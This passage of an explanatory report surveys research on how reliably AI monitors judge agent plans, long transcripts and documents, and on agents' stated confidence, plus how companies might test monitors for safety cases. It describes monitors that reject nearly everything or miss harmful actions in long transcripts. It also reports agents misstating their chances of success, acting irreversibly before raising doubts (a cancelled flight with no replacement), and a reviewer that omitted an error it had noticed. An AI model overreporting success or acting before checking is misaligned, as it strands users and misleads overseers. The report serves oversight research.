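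With one action in view, the staff would read about 42 rejected plans to find the 10 bad ones. With eight, they would have to read all 1,000, which they could have done without a monitor. Accuracy is no better a guide than the catch rate. The monitor that rejects everything is correct on 1% of these plans and one that approves everything is correct on 99%, but neither separates the bad plans from the good ones.

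Informedness weighs the two error rates equally, but a company may want to weigh them differently. Han and colleagues also tried other weightings for the three open-weight monitors. If 1% of plans are faulty, a view of one or two actions did best in their results unless a missed error is more than about 240 times as bad as a false rejection. Above that ratio, a longer view can do better, but hardly better than rejecting every plan without running a monitor.

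Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how far a catch rate can mislead. The test inserted single faults into correct runs by a simulated customer-support agent. One monitor, a 14-billion-parameter model, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the monitor could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each kind, but it flagged the matching sound runs just as often.

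The same model flagged all of those faults, and none of 100 sound runs, when it read the whole record with instructions to check each step. A smaller model with the same record and instructions flagged 99% of all faults, but also 100% of sound runs. These runs were only about six steps long, so a monitor can reject everything even when the record is short. Yin and colleagues found the same failure in checking programs written by models.

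### What the longer views hid

In the twin-plan test, the monitor had less information when it reviewed more actions at once. It could see the results of actions the agent had already carried out, but the test treated the actions under review as plans, so they had no results yet. A monitor reviewing one action saw the results of every action before it, while a monitor reviewing eight did not see the results of the first seven. The typical retail prompt shrank from 4,927 tokens to 3,264, so the test does not measure how monitors handle longer text.

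An agent might look up an order, find a black keyboard in it and plan to exchange it for a white one. A monitor that can't see what the lookup returned can't confirm that the order contains a keyboard. The monitors were instructed not to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, but they did so more often as more actions came into view. Complaints about missing evidence or results made up about a quarter of Llama's false rejections in retail with one or two actions in view, and nearly 60% with five or eight.

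To test this explanation, the researchers put the missing results back. Llama's false rejection rate with eight retail actions fell from 94% to 29%. Its catch rate also fell, from 97% to 78%, which suggests that many of its earlier catches had been indiscriminate. J rose from 0.04 to 0.49. When the researchers added filler text of about the same length instead, the false rejection rate stayed high, at 97%.

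Missing results therefore explain most of the retail decline, but not all of it, since J with two actions was still 0.60. In the app tasks, restoring the results raised J with eight actions from 0.19 to only 0.35. About 44% of those results were blank, so the monitor had less to gain, but there may also have been another problem.

*OpenComputer* (2026) also suggests that missing information can cause bad verdicts. It compared two ways of grading 120 finished computer tasks. A model that worked from selected screenshots agreed with human graders on 95 tasks, and a program that inspected the software's final state agreed on 113.

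A company can't show a monitor the results of actions that haven't happened. Han and colleagues had a second model predict those results, but with eight actions the predictions recovered only about a tenth of the improvement that real results gave, no more than filler did. A more promising approach would be to let the agent run its lookups, which change nothing, and review each change once the lookup results are in.

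### Too ready to reject, or unable to tell

A monitor can reject too many plans because it can't distinguish good plans from bad, or because it sets the bar for approval too high. To tell these causes apart, Han and colleagues had the monitors estimate the probability that a plan was faulty. In the app tasks, Opus's estimates stayed informative as plans got longer. With a cutoff chosen separately for each length, its J fell only from 0.67 with one action to 0.59 with eight, so its main problem was setting the bar too high.

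In retail, Opus's probability estimates themselves got worse. When it reviewed one action, it almost always gave a faulty plan a higher probability of error than a sound one. When it reviewed eight, it did so about 79% of the time, which is still well above chance, although its verdicts had become useless.

Adding examples to the prompt also changed the verdicts. With two sample plans marked as acceptable, Llama's false rejection rate on eight-action plans fell from 92% to 31%, and its catch rate fell from 97% to 75%. This comparison included only 26 sound plans, but it suggests that much of the blanket rejection was a default response that examples can change.

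More reasoning helped only when the material was short. Qwen3-32B's J on single retail actions was 0.52 without reasoning and 0.73 with it, but on eight actions it was 0.03 or 0.04 either way. GPT-5.6 Sol got worse at ranking plans as the material got longer, by about as much at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest.

Training helped much more. Before training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rejected every retail plan when shown eight actions. After training on examples of every length, it reached a J of 0.63 on tasks it hadn't seen, still without the missing results. The same model scored 0.04 when trained only on examples with one or two actions. The trained monitor may have learned to recognize the particular kinds of mistakes the researchers created, so it might do worse on mistakes an agent makes itself. Still, a small model couldn't have improved this much if eight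 actions were too many for it to judge.

### Few sound plans and short views

The retail figures rest on only 31 sound plans, compared with 200 for the app tasks, because few retail tasks had enough actions before a change to the database. Opus wrongly rejected one of the 31, a false rejection rate of 3%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 16%, so the 32 wrongly rejected plans in the example could be anywhere from 6 to 160. The result for eight actions is more secure, since even the low end of its range would mean about 880 rejections.

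Those plans also came from the benchmark's answer key. On correct plans an agent drafted itself, Llama wrongly rejected 9% with one action in view and 28% with eight, far below the 94% for answer-key plans. But the drafts were mostly lookups, which monitors were instructed to accept if the customer's request justified them. When the researchers placed drafted steps before a sound change to the database, Llama rejected 12 of 13 plans with eight actions in view. The false rejection rate in practice therefore probably depends on how often an agent plans changes before seeing the results it needs.

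The example of 1,000 plans also counts single reviews, but a monitor that sees one action at a time needs eight reviews for an eight-action task. If Opus wrongly rejected 3.2% of sound actions, and these errors were independent, it would stop about 23% of sound eight-action tasks. Han and colleagues estimate that Llama would let through 56% of sound eight-action retail tasks if it reviewed two actions at a time, 13% if it reviewed one at a time, and 7% if it reviewed all eight together. For the agent's own drafts, though, they estimate that reviewing all eight together would let through the most, at 72%.

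Eight actions are few compared with a session that lasts for days, and the study can't show what would happen with hundreds. Monitors that judge finished work don't necessarily reject everything. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a model reviewed completed customer-service episodes. It rejected 61% of the invalid retail episodes and 17% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.43. In a smaller set of airline episodes, it rejected 25 of 41 invalid ones and 7 of 17 correct ones, for a J of about 0.20.

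### Long transcripts and documents

Monitors can reject too little when the material is very long. Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that frontier models used as classifiers miss more harmful actions in very long transcripts than in shorter ones.

Research on ordinary documents also finds declines, but length is less clearly the cause. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, inserted errors into financial documents, such as a growth figure that contradicted a later table. F1 scores fell from 40% on documents of about 2,500 words to 17% on those of about 50,000.

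Part of that fall may come from how F1 is calculated. The long documents contained about as many errors each as the short ones, so there were many more sound sentences to flag by mistake. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound sentences. Its F1 would be about 65% with four errors in 100 sentences, but about 18% with four errors in 2,000, even though it judges each sentence as well as before. The long documents were also of different kinds, including prospectuses, and the models were old, such as GPT-4o.

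Human experts in the same study found 61% of the simplest errors, compared with 79% for GPT-4o. But 83% of the experts' flags were correct, compared with 39% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may have had an advantage in finding the errors because it had written them.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments of long texts with those of human experts and found that length had no consistent effect on accuracy. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on three of the six datasets: research reports, scientific surveys and long chains of reasoning. It was highest for texts of moderate length on a second set of research reports, and it showed no general decline on creative writing and medical reviews.

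Long texts misled the judges in other ways. One report of about 12,000 tokens had only a few sentences on the user's question, and the rest was related background. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A monitor with the same weakness might approve an agent's long, well-organized account of its work without noticing that the account never explains the action that mattered.

Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy from length alone. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), models read a long text and chose the better of two responses to it. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at both 4,000 and 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small model, was right 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens and about 58% at 8,000. The longest group had very few items, so the comparison is less reliable at that length.

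*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) held the length of its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several frontier models did well on the easier questions, but every model's performance dropped sharply as difficulty rose. A monitor that answers simple questions about a long log well may therefore fail on harder questions about a log of the same length.

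Models also miss many errors in documents of ordinary length. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewing systems on 115 scientific papers, each with one error inserted in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and three others did so in 15% to 21%. Sometimes the best system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. Finding the faulty step in an agent's record is also still harder when the record is long. *DeFA* (2026), a method built for this, identified the correct step in 46% of records with 11 to 32 steps and 17% of those with 33 to 130.

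### How this differs from puzzle collapse

Opus's fall from 0.95 to 0 over eight actions is a different failure from the similar-looking collapse on Tower of Hanoi. A model that collapses on a puzzle stops producing correct solutions. Opus still rejected every faulty plan, but failed because it also rejected the sound ones. Giving models the Tower of Hanoi algorithm didn't change where they collapsed, whereas giving Llama the missing results restored most of its lost performance in retail.

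The closer parallel is with the citation questions, where GPT-5.6 Sol answered "no" to nearly every question about a distant connection. In both cases, the model may have given a default answer when it couldn't establish what it needed. If so, a monitor that has to confirm an action is justified would reject it when in doubt, while one that has to find something harmful would approve it. No study here tests this directly, but it would explain how monitors can fail in opposite directions.

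When Han and colleagues let Llama defer a decision, it deferred on 19 of the 31 sound retail plans with eight actions in view, and 18 of those responses stated that it needed to see a result. Llama had detected that a result was missing, but having to choose between approving and rejecting had hidden this. Deferral wasn't a full solution, because J was only 0.18 on the plans Llama did decide, and people would have had to review the ones it deferred.

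A monitor that misses more errors in longer material hasn't necessarily reached a limit on reasoning. A reviewer can overlook a simple contradiction because the two figures are 40 pages apart, or notice a mistake and fail to report it. Reviewing shorter stretches may help, as splitting a task into steps did for the puzzles, if each stretch comes with the earlier results it depends on. Adding votes from longer views doesn't help. A majority vote across all five lengths gave Llama a J of 0.27 in retail, less than half its score when it saw only two actions.

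## Can the limit be known before it is passed?

Human overseers have limits too, so trust in a monitor depends less on whether it has a limit than on whether anyone knows where that limit is. A monitor that fails on sessions longer than an hour can still be useful if the company knows this and sends longer sessions to people. A more capable monitor that handles most full-day sessions, but fails at some unknown point, may be harder to use safely.

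A company can look for the limit in two ways. It can watch whether the model stops, expresses doubt or hands a case to a person when the work is too hard for it. The company can also test the model on work whose answers it already knows.

### What a drop in effort means

The models in the Apple study wrote less on the largest puzzles. If models always did this when a problem was beyond them, a company could treat unusually short reasoning as a warning. Researchers have explained this kind of drop in three ways.

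*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) attributes shorter output on harder math problems to models giving up. In failed attempts, average output fell from 79,100 tokens at the easiest level to 54,800 at the hardest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, so they seem to have dropped each approach sooner. But across all attempts, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more at the hardest level than at the easiest.

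Stopping early could also be a sensible way to save tokens, as Chan suggested for Tower of Hanoi. A model that did this well would use its tokens where they gained the most. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) tested this with exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, in which the token budget got tighter as the exam got longer. A question's point value had almost no effect on how many tokens the models used on it. Its position had a much larger effect, with later questions getting fewer tokens. Harder questions did get more, but this effect shrank by two-thirds between the shortest exam and the longest. The models apparently kept working once they had started a hard question, without deciding beforehand that it deserved the effort. This is evidence against planned saving, although dividing a budget among questions is different from deciding whether to attempt one huge puzzle.

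*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* proposes a third explanation, interpreting the fall in Gemini's tokens per request as "an implicit recognition of task infeasibility". But when two copies of Gemini took turns, they kept writing at length while failing, and the study suggests that they recognized the puzzle as solvable. Both setups used the same puzzles, so the same model must have judged the same puzzle both infeasible and solvable for this explanation to hold. Because it fits both high and low effort, a company can't use it to decide when to worry.

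*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) separates noticing that a problem is hard from deciding how much more work to put into it. This distinction may help here, because a model could notice the difficulty and still carry on. *OckBench* (2025) found that OpenAI models' token use on problems they rarely solved varied widely and was often large. Long reasoning is therefore no sign that a model is within its limit, though unusually short reasoning may still justify a second look.

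### Errors the model doesn't notice

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had five Qwen models attempt 600 math problems eight times each and used GPT-5 to classify the incorrect solutions. GPT-5 classified 54% to 62% of each model's wrong answers as having drifted off course by looping, repeating themselves, becoming incoherent, switching to another problem or building on invented facts. Kim and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse", meaning a breakdown within a single answer rather than a fall in accuracy to near zero as problems grow. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but drift accounted for about the same share of them.

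Kim and colleagues say the drift usually goes unnoticed because each step looks reasonable after the one before. A Qwen model identified a mistake and went on to the right answer in fewer than 1% of responses. But the 54% to 62% figure probably overestimates hidden drift, because GPT-5 was told that the solutions were wrong and given a list of patterns to look for, some of which are easy to detect. In one transcript, for example, a model was still restating the same algebraic identity at step 245, and a simple program could have caught the repetition.

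Those models had no training in long reasoning. Reasoning models question themselves far more often, and 22% to 35% of their successful self-corrections began with no visible error. But on average, only 24% of such doubts came when the model was on a wrong path. A monitor that passed a case to a person whenever its reasoning contained a "wait" would hand over many cases that it was judging correctly.

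The doubts can still help the model correct its mistakes. When the researchers cut off failed solutions partway and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% ended with the right answer.

### Stated confidence during a long task

A company can also ask an agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with 100 difficult coding tasks, using a second copy of each model to judge the first copy's work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks, most of which involved searching the web for obscure facts. Both found large gaps between stated confidence and actual success:

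| Study | Model and task | When asked | Average stated chance | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex, coding | After finishing | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, coding | After finishing | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, coding | After finishing | 61% | 27% |
| Li and colleagues | Five models, research | Halfway | 77% | 31% |
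| Li and colleagues | Five models, research | After finishing | 65% | 31% |

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which tested agents on long, specialized tasks, also found them overconfident on average. The reasoning setting had virtually no effect on this overconfidence, so giving a model more room to reason may not reduce it.

Overconfidence alone wouldn't be a serious problem. If successful runs always got higher confidence scores than failed ones, a company could set a higher cutoff. The usefulness of a cutoff depends on how often a successful run scores higher than a failed one, which would be 50% of the time by chance. In the research tasks, Li and colleagues found that this happened 85% of the time at the end of a run but at most 60% of the time halfway through.

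Suppose a company flags every run with a stated confidence below 90%. The published figures imply that a check at the end of a run would catch 76% of failures and wrongly flag about 17% of successes, for a J of about 0.59. A check halfway through would catch 96% of failures but also flag nearly 90% of successes, for a J below 0.1.

Li and colleagues think early confidence means little because agents keep changing direction. On one set of research questions, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of approach, such as "let me try a different approach", with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence in a line of search is not much use once the agent has dropped it. An agent investigating a suspicious session would probably change direction often too. In command-line tasks, where agents did so less often, confidence measured halfway through a run ranked a success above a failure 66% to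 78% of the time.

One recommendation is to let the agent finish and restart the task if its confidence is low, which worked better than interrupting it midway and used similar resources. That may suit an investigation that only produces a report, but it doesn't suit a monitor that has to stop a harmful action before it happens.

Final confidence was much less informative in the coding study. Successful patches received higher confidence estimates than failed ones only 51% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

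The two studies may disagree because their agents saw different evidence. Kaddour and colleagues didn't let the judging copies run any code, so the copies had to decide whether a patch looked right. A research agent, by contrast, can check whether a name fits all the clues in the question, and a command-line agent can see whether its program works. If this explains the disagreement, stated confidence will be least useful on judgments that produce no feedback, which are the ones where a company most needs it.

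Asking a model to find faults instead of giving a verdict can reduce its overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told the judging copies to look for bugs, the share of failed patches that received at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad patches, so it became less confident but no better at telling them apart. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad patches, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

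### Training an agent to predict failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen agent to state its chance of completing the task at each step. The training reward included 1 − (c − Y)^2, where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This term is highest on average when the agent states its actual chance of success. If that chance is 30%, the term averages 0.79 when the agent states 30% and 0.43 when it states 90%.

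On simulated household tasks, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success shrank from 42 percentage points to less than 12 after training. The trained agent's confidence at its first step often predicted which tasks it would fail. Its confidence was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

For many purposes, it may be enough for an agent to recognize the tasks it always fails, so that it can hand them over before starting. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks, for example, depended more on the task than on luck. But the confidence training was done with a small model on simple simulated tasks, and it required the outcome of every attempt. In tests on recorded runs, the length of the run and of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained confidence did in two of three environments.

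### Recognizing when not to act

An agent also has to act on its doubts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one version the agent should do what the user asks, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask a question. For example, two records might give different dates for the approved version of a document. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%.

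Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models got less than half right. Some agents acted first and raised the problem afterward. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook might cancel it, find no suitable replacement and then report that it couldn't complete the request, leaving the traveler with no flight.

The ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to do the tasks, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be better at handing over. The test doesn't directly measure whether a model recognizes its own limits, because an agent could find the reason to stop in the instructions, the tools or the records, whereas a task that is simply too long offers no such evidence.

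### Extrapolating from small sizes

Since models give such unreliable warnings, a company has to find most limits by testing. Long tests are expensive, so it would like to predict their results from short ones. This can work if errors build up steadily, because the model will already fail occasionally on short tasks, and that failure rate helps predict the rate on longer ones. If failure is abrupt, the model may pass every short test, and its perfect scores won't show at what length it starts to fail.

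A company can find out which kind of failure it faces by making a prediction and checking it:

1. It runs the model at several small sizes, with enough trials to see some failures.
2. It converts each size to a number of steps, such as the number of moves in Tower of Hanoi.
3. It fits a curve to the results. With a steady error rate, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as steps increase.
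4. It writes down the predicted success rate for larger sizes, with a margin of error, before testing them.
5. It tests those sizes. If the results fall outside the margin, the curve is wrong and the company shouldn't use it for anything longer.

The choice of curve matters a great deal. *A model of errors in transformers* found that a steady, independent error rate fitted its results poorly. It proposes that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier text, add up until they pass a threshold and produce a wrong token. Accuracy then stays near 100% for a while before falling quickly. In the simplest version of its formula, which assumes that errors can push the model in two independent directions, the success rate on a task of length c is:

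1 − e^(−1/(r × c^2))

Here r measures how noisy the model is. Suppose that a model solves 90 of 100 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with six disks. These are illustrative predictions from the two curves, both set to pass through that result:

| Disks | Moves | Steady error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 65% | 13% |
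| 9 | 511 | 43% | 3% |

The model with the better score at five disks does far worse at eight. The two would be hard to tell apart with only 25 attempts at five disks, as in the Apple study, because a model with a 95% success rate has a 27% chance of getting all 25 right. A test at eight disks would easily separate them. Allowing for chance in the six-disk result, a steady error rate predicts a score of roughly 46% to 79%, well above 13%.

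Even a curve that fits a model's results can stop predicting them if the model changes its method. The noise formula matched most of the study's results, which came from about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro used its own method to add long numbers. The study suggests that Gemini used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt required a particular method, the results fitted the curve again. Claude also changed its method on puzzles with nine or more disks, where it stopped working through the moves, and no curve fitted to smaller puzzles would have predicted that change.

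Extrapolation is therefore most useful for choosing what to test next. The tests also need to cover the sizes in between, because results can be uneven, as GPT-5.2's were on Checker Jumping.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a model's true failure rate is f, it will pass all of n independent trials with probability (1 − f)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, a company needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%. For small f, that takes about 3/f trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. Claiming a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials with no failures, and claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one trial fails, the total needed for the 1% claim rises to about 470.

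If the failure rate can jump as sessions get longer, passing 300 short sessions establishes nothing about long ones, so the company needs about 300 trials at each length it relies on. To test a monitor, it needs 300 faulty records and 300 sound ones at each length, because the catch rate and the false rejection rate need separate tests. Five lengths would take 3,000 records with known answers.

Nobody has tests on that scale for very long tasks. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and an agent that completed all of them could still fail up to about 9% of similar tasks. Running each task six times wouldn't give 186 independent trials, because an agent that passes a task once is likely to pass it again.

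Repeating tests is still worthwhile because it shows whether a model can be relied on for a task it has already done. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%.

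A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each question would get five in a row right 86% of the time, so a model that scores very well on single questions can still fail often over many. The exam may make models look worse on easy questions than they generally are, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the errors, which matters less for a monitor that reads text. The questions are all short, so length can't explain the inconsistency.

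### When nobody knows the right answer

All these tests require someone to know which answers are right. That is hardest for the longest and most difficult work, where experts may disagree or lack time to check. Even the people who marked the failed runs in LongRCA Bench often disagreed about where a run went wrong.

Models can agree and still be wrong, so a company that uses their agreement as a substitute for the answer can be misled. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success or failure on coding tasks before any work began. All three made the same prediction 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of the patches and were right about 38% of those, which is still worse than tossing a coin.

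Planting errors is more promising. A company could add a known fault to work it can't fully judge and see whether the monitor finds it. The company could then estimate the catch rate for that kind of fault, though not for subtler ones that nobody thought to plant. It still couldn't measure the false rejection rate, because if the monitor rejects the original version, it may have found a real mistake. The twin-plan test avoided this problem only because the researchers started with plans they knew to be correct.

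The company could also test the monitor on somewhat easier work that experts can check, and assume that the results carry over to the harder work. This is also extrapolation, but without testing the prediction at the larger size. The assumption would be more plausible if performance declined steadily on the checkable work, and would have little support if performance dropped abruptly.

These gaps matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If an AI company's safety case relies on a monitor that watches week-long sessions, it should include the monitor's catch rate and false rejection rate on sessions of that length, and the number of independent test cases behind each figure. If the company has tested only shorter sessions, the safety case needs a separate argument that the monitor won't fail abruptly somewhere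 between the tested length and a week. If nobody can establish the right verdicts, the safety case can't rest on measured accuracy, and the company would need protections that work even when the monitor is wrong, such as keeping backups and denying the agent permission to delete them.
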